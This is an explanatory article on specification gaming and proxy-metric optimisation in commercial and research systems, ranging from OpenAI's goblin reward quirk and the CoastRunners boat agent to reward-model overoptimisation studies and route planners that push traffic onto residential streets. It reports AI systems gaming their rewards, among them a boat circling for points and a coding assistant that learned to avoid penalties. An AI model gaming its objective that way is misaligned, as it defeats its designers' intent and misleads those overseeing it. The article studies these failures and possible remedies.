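# Specification gaming and narrow metric optimisation in deployed commercial systems

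## What specification gaming is and when a commercial system counts as a case

Specification gaming is when software improves the metric its designers set but doesn't achieve what they wanted. OpenAI had a mild case when it trained ChatGPT to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward it used happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company eventually traced the habit to this reward, which it then removed.

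The case did almost no harm, but it includes every part of the problem. An objective is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise, which here was a reward score. The designer's intent is the outcome that the people who set the objective wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. OpenAI wanted a playful, enthusiastic assistant. Playfulness can't be measured directly, so OpenAI used the reward as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they care about.

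The usual definition of specification gaming comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Specification gaming*, they defined it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attribute the failure to the specification, because an algorithm that finds a loophole is optimising its objective well. A weaker algorithm might have missed the loophole and come closer to what the designer intended. They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any assumptions the designers didn't think to state, as well as the formula for the score.

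Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system trained with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. Usage varies, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction is useful for commercial software because much of it, including most route planners, optimises a number without receiving rewards.

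Specification gaming differs from poor performance on the specified objective. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (what the designer writes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In gaming, the system's behaviour fits the design specification but departs from the ideal specification.

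### How a metric gets into a system

The most direct way to give a system an objective is to write a formula. The formula scores each possible plan, and planning software searches for the plan with the lowest score. A route planner, for example, might assign each stretch of road an expected travel time and return the path with the smallest total. If the main road takes 600 seconds and a back street past a school takes 590, the planner returns the back street, because it is faster and the formula has no term for children crossing. This method involves no learning, and anyone who can read the formula can see what it counts and what it leaves out.

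Many systems instead learn to predict a label, which is the answer attached to each example in their training data. Training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible, so whatever the labels record becomes the target. Rudner and Toner give the example of a tool Amazon once built to rate job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the model on the résumés of people it had hired before, so the model learned to favour résumés that resembled theirs. Amazon's past hiring was skewed by gender, and the model reproduced that skew, marking down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to notice. "Gaming" is a slightly odd word for this, since the model found no clever trick and had accurately learned the wrong target. The case still meets DeepMind's definition,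 though it is unclear how far Amazon ever relied on the tool.

When developers train with a reward, the model acts or answers, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score can come from a formula, the points in a game, or a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to score another model's outputs. This route is the hardest to inspect because nobody lists the resulting behaviour in advance. To find the source of the goblins in ChatGPT's responses, OpenAI had to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins.

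The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, where that reward never applied. OpenAI's explanation is that training on a reward in one setting can change behaviour in others, and that developers may then reuse the model's own answers as training examples. The spillover is a side effect of gaming rather than more gaming, since those answers had no Nerdy score to raise. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of the creatures.

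Real products often combine these routes. A social media feed may use one model to predict the probability that a user will click on each post, with clicks as the label, and then rank posts with a formula that uses the prediction. The metric can diverge from the intent at either step.

### The boat race

The best-known laboratory example dates from December 2016, when OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect that aim and trained the agent on the score.

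The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race. Its score was still about 20% higher on average than human players achieved, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

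The example is clear because the intent was obvious to everyone and the failure was visible on a screen, which is rarely true of commercial cases. Rudner and Toner point out that such crude exploits usually come to light well before deployment, and that the more worrying ones are subtler and appear only over long periods or at large scale. Much of the familiar material is nonetheless either experimental, like most of the 60 or so examples that DeepMind's researchers had collected by 2020, or imaginary, like the paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Examples from products have appeared since, including a coding assistant that learned to avoid penalties.

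### Goodhart's law

The general idea predates this software. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later, shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The boat shows one way this happens. A measure is useful because it tracks something else. In CoastRunners, points track progress as long as players are racing, because a boat that follows the course passes the targets on the way. An optimiser selects for high values of the measure wherever they occur, including places where the measure does not track the goal. The lagoon was one of those places, and human players had no particular reason to spend time there.

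The law describes a tendency, not how often it occurs, and some proxies remain reliable when optimised. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has made much of its greatest progress on tasks where a good-enough proxy is easy to find, such as image classification, where the error rate on labelled pictures stands in for the ability to recognise any picture. That a company optimises a proxy is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. The law is also too broad to identify specification gaming, because it applies equally to schools, central banks and sales teams.

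### A three-part test

A commercial system counts as a case when three things are true. Part of the system optimises a measure, either by searching for the best option or through training. The measure is stated in a formula, a label or a reward, so that a reader can tell which number improved. The designer would reject the result on seeing how the system improved the measure.

This is close to the definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and the model's developers or users did not intend it. The test here leaves out users and depends on what the people who set the objective intended. Including users works well enough in an experiment, but in a market, customers and companies routinely want different things, so a pricing program would count as a case of specification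 gaming every time a shopper disliked a price.

Ordinary bugs do not count as specification gaming because no optimiser produced them. Richardson (2026), in *Uber drivers say £80 goodwill payment fails to cover three days lost*, reported that Uber's system failed to warn drivers in London that their profile photographs were about to expire, and that they could not access the platform from 14 to 17 August 2026. The GMB, a trade union, estimates that this affected hundreds of drivers. Uber did not want this outcome, but the fault was a missing alert, and there is no sign that locking drivers out improved any metric the software was optimising.

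The distinction is less clear when an optimiser exploits a bug. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming because, in their view, the designers' real mistake was to assume there was no such bug. Their hypothetical example is a traffic-optimisation system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. *AI Finds A Way* also classes both exploited glitches and flawed scores as reward hacking, but calls the boundary between them fuzzy. A rough test is whether a better optimiser would exploit the flaw more. It would make more use of a loophole that raises its score, but it would have no effect on Uber's missing alert.

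Cases where people game a metric fail the test for a different reason, which is that the optimiser is a person. In 2026, employees at some technology companies began "tokenmaxxing", or driving up their use of AI tools as measured in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use and, as Munis (2026) reported, gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Total use on the leaderboard passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* cites a *Financial Times* finding that Amazon staff admitted to using AI for irrelevant tasks to raise their numbers. This is a clear example of Goodhart's law, but the software only counted tokens and did not optimise anything itself.

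The same separation between those who do the gaming and what they game applies when people game a learned model. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses a model that is trained on unmanipulated data and then used on people who know how it scores them. Suppose a lender's model multiplies an item on an application by a weight *β*, and that inflating the item by *a* costs the applicant (*c*/2)*a*², where *c* measures how hard the item is to fake. The applicant gains *βa* in score. The gain minus the cost is greatest at *a* = *β*/*c*, which makes the score too high by *β*²/*c*. Doubling the weight quadruples the error, so the items that the model relies on most become the least trustworthy. A lender who knows *c* can subtract the expected inflation and predict accurately again, although applicants still bear the cost of faking.

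Harm that a company knows about and accepts is not specification gaming. Rudner and Toner note that a system with a well-specified objective can still do damage if its designer is malicious or indifferent. If managers see a side effect, work out what removing it would cost and leave the objective alone, the system is doing what they have decided it should do. That may well be worse than specification gaming, but it calls for a different remedy, since a better metric will not help a company that is content with the one it has. A system can also stop being a case of specification gaming if the company comes to accept behaviour that would have appalled the designers at first.

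### Why outsiders struggle to establish intent

An outsider can often work out that a system optimises, and sometimes what it optimises, but it is much harder to tell whether the designer would reject the result. Accounts of Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, conflict on this point. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces competition law, alleges that Amazon designed Nessie for the "sole purpose" of manipulating other online stores into raising their prices, and that by Amazon's own calculations it brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. If so, Nessie did what Amazon wanted, and this was not specification gaming. An Amazon spokesman, however, told Fortune (2023) that the company built Nessie to stop its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and scrapped it because it "didn't work as intended". That could equally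 describe specification gaming or a project that never did very much.

The company holds the evidence that would decide between these accounts. GeekWire reported that the first public version of the complaint blacked out much of its description of the algorithm, and even the details now public emerged only through a lawsuit. According to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), a judge in Seattle is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, though Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported that the two sides have disagreed about whether to keep to a late-March start. Until then, both accounts are claims by interested parties.

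Without a lawsuit, outsiders tend to guess what a company intended. Rudner and Toner treat social media feeds that promote extremist content as a misspecification, reasoning that the ideal would "presumably" be to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. That assumption is charitable and quite plausible, but a critic who thinks the company knew and did not mind would not classify the same feed as a misspecification. Even full access to internal information would leave some cases unresolved, because designers often have no view about an outcome until they see it. DeepMind's researchers place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from exploits to welcome surprises, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and say they have no objective way to tell the two apart.

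A company's later actions are better evidence of whether it rejects the behaviour than its statements are. Changing the objective, as OpenAI did when it removed the goblin-friendly reward, is a fairly strong sign of rejection. A change made only after bad press is a weaker sign, because the company may have objected only to the publicity. The FTC similarly attributes Amazon's 2019 pause of Nessie to regulatory scrutiny, and says that a senior executive asked in January 2022 about turning it back on.

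All this skews the public record. The goblin case is easy to classify because OpenAI searched its training data and published what it found. That case involved a quirk that some users liked. A company has much less reason to publish a similar account when the unwanted behaviour was making it money.

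## Why optimising a partial metric damages what it leaves out

Most commercial metrics measure only part of what a company wants. An omitted attribute is something the designer values but the metric leaves out. Optimising a metric can damage an omitted attribute even when the software has no bugs and nobody means any harm, because the metric and the attribute often compete for the same limited resource. This is easiest to see in a mathematical model, which specifies what the designer wants and so avoids the disputes about intent that surround cases like Project Nessie.

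### A delivery firm with 100 units of effort

Suppose a delivery firm has 100 units of effort to divide between speed, *s*, and care, *c*, so that *s* + *c* = 100. Care includes keeping parcels out of the rain and slowing down near schools. The firm values both, but each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. We can represent the true value with a simple formula that has this property, √*s* + √*c*. The firm can time its deliveries but has no good measure of care, so it sets its planning software to maximise *s*, starting from *s* = 30.

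| Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 13.84 |
| 40 | 60 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 14.07 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

At first the software helps. Speed is scarce at *s* = 30, so another unit of it adds about 0.09 to the true value, while losing the unit of care it replaces subtracts about 0.06. These amounts are equal at *s* = 50, where the true value peaks. Beyond that point, each extra unit of speed adds less value than the lost care takes away, but the software keeps converting care into speed because its objective is still rising. It stops at *s* = 100, when no care is left to convert and the true value is 28% lower than at the start.

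A pilot would probably mislead the firm. If it tries the software on a small scale and moves *s* from 30 to 40, value rises by 0.23, so the pilot succeeds. If managers assume that the next 60 units will do as well as the first ten, they will expect a value of about 15.4 but get 10. The firm could gain at most 0.30 from this software and lose as much as 3.84, but the pilot's speed figures don't show this, since they look equally good all the way up.

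### The general result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this for any number of attributes. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each one. A cost function *C* also rises with each attribute, and a state of the world is feasible only if *C* ≤ 0. Each attribute has a lower bound. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy step by step towards its highest feasible value.

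Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the machine has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound. Reducing that attribute slightly frees some of the resource and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it. The machine can then use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy does count, which raises the proxy. So the machine had not reached the highest value, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. In the delivery firm's case, the software could still increase speed by taking effort away from any remaining care.

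The argument requires only that the functions are continuous and that the attributes compete for a resource. It doesn't depend on how the software searches or how cleverly its designers weighted the attributes they counted. The attributes don't compete while a firm is still wasting effort, because it can gain speed by cutting the waste without reducing care, and the trade-off begins only when the waste is gone.

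Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may do little harm if the attribute never mattered much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. The first is compactness, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible with the available resources or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Given compactness, optimisation will end up below any chosen level of utility if that attribute's lower bound is low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture them with an attribute's "sensitivity", which is how much utility another unit adds relative to the resources it uses.

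Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content feed whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. A feed that maximises a proxy made up of only the first two scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. When they simulated the feed, true value rose, levelled off and then fell, and it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the proxy included.

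### The same problem in pay

Economists had found a similar pattern in people thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage when the theory of the time gave employers good reason to pay for results. Their model can account for fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) summarises the foundational result as agents distorting their effort towards measurable tasks. If the delivery firm paid its drivers by the parcel, they would hurry, and the firm might do better to pay a flat wage and accept slower deliveries.

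How much effort shifts depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier. For a driver with a full van, speed and care are substitutes. Loading the van in delivery order complements both, because the driver finds each parcel sooner and has less need to throw the others about.

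The comparison with software fails when the driver is paid a fixed wage. That driver will usually still take some care, out of habit, pride or a wish to keep the job, but an optimiser without an objective does nothing useful, so the company has to give it some number to optimise.

### Whether any simplified metric is safe

One hope is to find a simplified metric that never improves when the true outcome gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this property formally. Let *J*₁ be the true value of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let *J*₂ be its score on the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, such that *J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) but *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′). Switching from *π*′ to *π* would then raise the score but lower the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

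"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, meaning that a higher proxy score can come with a lower true value. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. In this setting, a proxy can safely leave out rooms that together are worth no more than any single room it includes.

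The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true value. A robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true value, so the proxy ranks the two robots wrongly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every stochastic policy (one that chooses actions with set probabilities), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly hardly simplifies the true reward, and the software has nothing to optimise if the proxy is constant.

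This result applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step. It does not apply to a finite list of policies, for which a useful unhackable proxy always exists provided that the policies differ in what they do. The definition is also very strict, because even the smallest reversal counts. If the delivery firm alternates daily between *s* = 30 and *s* = 50, its average speed is 40 and its average value is 13.99. A steady *s* = 39 is slower but worth 14.06. Speed is therefore a hackable metric even in the range where raising it is good for the firm, although this reversal is too small to worry a manager.

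Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They add that their definition counts policies an optimiser would be very unlikely to find, such as one in which a robot learning to wash dishes happens to solve climate change. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but does not establish how often partial metrics do harm or how much.

### Measured curves

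Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to a true score as software optimises a proxy for it. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score and called it the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's output to serve as proxies. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

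The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the formula *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the distance the optimised model has moved from the original, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues define *d* as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*, so a model moved twice the best distance scores no better than the original. For reinforcement learning the formula was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the best distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

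Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score. Ordinary random error in the proxy, one of the four variants of Goodhart's law, can't by itself explain why the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues show that with well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

The language models in that study belonged to the GPT-3 series, so its specific numbers are now out of date. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, later studied how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once *K* passes log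 *M*, further optimisation brings no more gain and may do harm.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the *K* they can support. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The experiments agreed well with this, although in some of them a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. The proxies in both studies were imprecise copies of the whole gold model, with no attribute deliberately left out, so over-optimisation can occur even when a metric has no obvious gap.

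*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises the pattern behind the boat race, where points tracked progress only while players were racing. In the paper, a proxy is correlated if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations that a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues' and closer to what a company needs to know, which is whether it would have done better by changing nothing.

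In each of five simulated environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward until optimisation broke that link. In one, self-driving cars raised average traffic speed by blocking on-ramps. In another, which simulated insulin treatment for diabetes, the true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. Optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −72,600 under the base policy to −599,000.

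### Neth's objection

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem but argues that compactness, the condition in their second, is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because harm follows only if the omitted attributes can fall far enough. In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty share a budget and start at 2 each, for a total value of 4. Maximising happiness alone leaves no beauty but raises the total slightly, to about 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can still do harm in such cases. The delivery firm's value, for example, can't fall below 10, but the firm still loses more than a quarter of its original value.

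Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if the best feasible outcome always keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The first theorem then implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually does worse than doing nothing.

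Both conditions hold for the delivery firm. Its best plan includes 50 units of care, and its starting value of 13.84 is higher than anything it could achieve without care. But suppose speed matters much more to its customers, so that the true value is 3√*s* + √*c*. The best plan is now *s* = 90, worth 31.62, which still includes some care, so Minimal Balance holds. The firm starts at 24.80 and maximising speed takes it to 30, so Actual Balance fails. This firm should use the metric if it has nothing better, even though the result will be slightly below the best possible.

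Neth's correction therefore seems right, and companies can try to apply it by checking whether they would be worse off than today with none of the omitted attribute. Neth's broader conclusion is harder to accept for commercial software. Neth argues that true value is usually too complicated to write down and that proxies eventually fail, and so doubts that maximising any function is a good way to make decisions in the long run. But a planner that a company retunes every few months may never reach the long run, and Neth acknowledges that the theorems cover where optimisation ends, not how fast it gets there. Forces outside the model, such as drivers who ignore the app, can also sustain an omitted attribute, although Neth thinks it unwise to count on them.

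### What the model implies for remedies

The most direct remedy is a constraint, a limit that the software must keep to even when breaking it would raise the objective. If the delivery firm insists on at least 40 units of care, the software stops at *s* = 60 and the true value is 14.07. The floor needn't be exact, since anything from 30 to 70 leaves the firm no worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under a stricter constraint, which holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true value. But the firm must measure care well enough to enforce the floor, and it left care out of the objective because it couldn't measure it. A constraint also protects only the attributes it covers. If drivers' rest draws on the same effort and is left unconstrained, the software will cut rest to gain speed.

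Adding care to the objective as a second metric requires the same measurement, and a weighted sum of the raw measures can't favour a balance because it doesn't reflect diminishing returns. Suppose the firm maximises *s* + *wc*, where *w* is the weight on care. The software puts everything into speed at *w* = 0.9 and everything into care at *w* = 1.1, while at *w* = 1 every split scores 100. If the firm instead maximises √*s* + 0.5√*c*, which gives care only half its proper weight, the software stops at *s* = 80 with a true value of 13.42. That is worse than where the firm started but much better than the 10 it gets by putting everything into speed. In this example, getting the shape of the objective roughly right matters more than getting the weight exactly right.

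A firm can stop optimising early without measuring care, but it needs some sign that overall value has begun to fall. Speed is still rising when value peaks, so the firm needs other evidence, such as complaints or damage claims, which may arrive late or change for unrelated reasons.

A related approach limits how far the software can move from existing practice. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence did little more than stop the optimisation sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by penalising changes in the situations a system brings about as well as in its actions. Both matter because slightly smaller insulin doses can add up to dangerous glucose levels. With this penalty, the true score in the insulin simulation was −47,600, better than the base policy's and close to the −43,400 of a system trained on the true reward.

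They also derived a lower bound on the true gain, (1/*r*)(*G* − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²)), where *G* is the gain in the proxy and *χ*² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. Both gains are in standard deviations. With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when *χ*² = 1, but at *χ*² = 4 the bound falls to −0.25, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most pessimistic argument for restraint. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser with a fixed, outcome-based objective does catastrophically badly unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The proof assumes that the optimiser knows its environment thoroughly, and its basic form also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals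 nothing about any other. Neither assumption fits a delivery planner. A more modest result in the paper, called Goldilocks' Law, is easier to apply. Even when the designer can supply only a little information, there is a proxy that beats doing nothing if the optimisation is weak enough.

Updating the objective lets a firm keep improving after its first metric stops being useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest basing the proxy, at each review, on the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive. For the delivery firm, that means speed until *s* = 50 and care after that. They prove that this produces steady improvement if the software doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough between reviews and leaves people able to change its objective. Neth objects that finding these sensitivities requires measuring true value, and a company that could do that would hardly need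 a proxy. Human feedback may partly avoid this problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy and includes a proof that, under its assumptions, optimising the corrected proxy does no worse than a reference policy on the true reward.

The timing of reviews also matters. If the delivery firm's software shifts 10 units of effort a week from care to speed, the true value peaks after two weeks, returns to its starting level after four and reaches its lowest point after seven. Managers who first review the results after four weeks will find that speed has more than doubled and the true value is the same as before, so they may well leave the software running.

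## Travel time as the target: route planners, delivery deadlines and self-driving cars

Travel time is one of the easiest things in transport to measure. A phone in a moving car records it continuously, and nearly every traveller wants to shorten it. But it doesn't measure the effects on people who live beside the road, or the risks someone took to save a minute. Companies already use travel time to guide drivers and set delivery deadlines. The evidence on self-driving cars comes mostly from simulations, with some data now from real streets.

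### How a route planner fills a back street

A route planner returns the path with the shortest total travel time. Lorente Martínez notes in *When Accidents Become Design Choices* that Google does not disclose which algorithm Google Maps uses, but thinks it is probably a version of Dijkstra's or A*, two standard methods. The choice matters little here because both look for the quickest path.

A route planner updates its expected travel times using speeds from phones already on the road. The main road is normally fastest, but as it fills up, its expected time rises until a residential street becomes quicker, and the planner sends the next driver that way. It treats the rest of the traffic as fixed, even though its own directions to thousands of drivers help to create that traffic.

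*POTs* (2018) models how the navigation app Waze reroutes highway drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town that normally takes four minutes to drive through. In the model, Waze starts sending drivers through Leonia as soon as the highway takes longer than four minutes.

A small example shows who gains and who loses. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour can take either a main road or a back street. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The back street takes 14 minutes plus three minutes for every 100 cars. Suppose also that the noise, fumes and danger from each car on the back street do as much harm to its residents, taken together, as a 12-minute delay does to a driver.

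| Cars on back street | Main road (minutes) | Back street (minutes) | Drivers' total | Residents' cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 19,300 | 600 | 19,900 |
| 150 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18,500 | 1,800 | 20,300 |
| 200 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 18,400 | 2,400 | 20,800 |

With no cars on the back street, a driver who switches saves six minutes. The planner keeps diverting cars until the two routes take equally long, which happens at 150 cars. Every driver is then 1.5 minutes better off, and the app has done what its users asked. But the residents lose more than the drivers gain, and their loss is an omitted attribute in the planner's objective, as care was in the delivery firm's. Unlike the delivery firm's customers, the residents can't switch to another app, because they aren't customers.

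*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists several harms: traffic jams, noise, pollution, danger outside schools, blocked access to hospitals and wear on roads that local authorities have to repair. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of one of the steepest streets in the Los Angeles area blamed navigation apps for a string of crashes. This is a complaint, not a measurement of the apps' effect, and such a steep street was probably never very safe.

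### How large the effect is

Route-planning apps are in commercial use, but most of the figures for their effects come from simulations. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) modelled what happens as more drivers use them. With no app users, roughly the situation in 2005, most traffic stayed on the freeway even when it was slow. As use grew, traffic moved to streets with lights and stop signs, which engineers had not designed to carry it. Traffic then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver can save time by switching route, although a different arrangement might be better for everyone.

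City Monitor reports a Los Angeles comparison by Alexandre Bayen, director of the Institute of Transportation Studies at UC Berkeley. Among people driving with a navigation app, roughly three in four were on local roads for more than four minutes in every hour. Among those driving without one, the share was below 30%. It is not clear whether these figures describe real or simulated drivers. If the drivers were real, some of the gap may be because people use apps when the roads are bad or the area is unfamiliar.

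The best evidence from navigation products is mixed. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) fed route recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox into simulated city traffic and varied the share of drivers who followed them. As that share rose, the recommended routes concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic they also reduced emissions when few drivers followed them, but the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as more did. A city that tested one of these services on a few hundred drivers would therefore probably see a benefit that might not last with wider use.

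Towns have tried to keep out through traffic by making their streets slower. In the Leonia model, changes that raise the driving time on a street by up to 75% keep Waze's traffic out until the average speed on the highway falls to 19 mph. *POTs* warns that the cars then probably go elsewhere, which moves the harm to another town. The changes also slow down the residents they are meant to protect.

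### Constraining the search

Lorente Martínez proposes changing the search instead. The planner would still look for a fast route for its user, but it would weigh the driver's gain against the harm to overall traffic and rule out routes that do too much harm. For example, it could exclude a route that leaves a jammed highway and rejoins it a little further on. Lorente Martínez calls this a hybrid strategy because it serves the individual driver within limits set by the interests of others.

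One way to implement it is an artificial currency. Each driver starts with the same number of tokens, which nobody can buy or trade. Drivers spend tokens to take routes that burden others and earn them by taking considerate routes, so they save tokens for days when they are in a hurry. Lorente Martínez cites a simulation by Salazar and colleagues of a two-road network, in which such a scheme achieved the best overall traffic flow and caused drivers less discomfort than a central planner that ignored how urgent each trip was.

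The main obstacle is commercial. In the example above, the best combined result has 50 cars an hour on the back street, but that street is still four minutes quicker, so drivers would switch to any app that offered it. Lorente Martínez accepts that a navigation company has little reason to give its users a worse route, and that making the planner weigh traffic as a whole would achieve little unless every service did it.

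The proposal could also leave residents worse off if it measures harm to everyone else as delay to other drivers. In the table, the drivers' total is lowest with 200 cars on the back street, 50 more than the selfish planner sends. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) found the same pattern in a simulation of San Jose, California. When each driver took the quickest route, neighbourhood streets carried 4% of all miles driven. Their share rose to 5% when the simulation minimised total travel time for the whole city, and to 11% when it minimised total fuel. The fuel version also raised delay on those streets from 62 hours to 900 and exposed many more schools to medium or heavy traffic. To protect residents, a planner therefore needs a separate term or limit for them.

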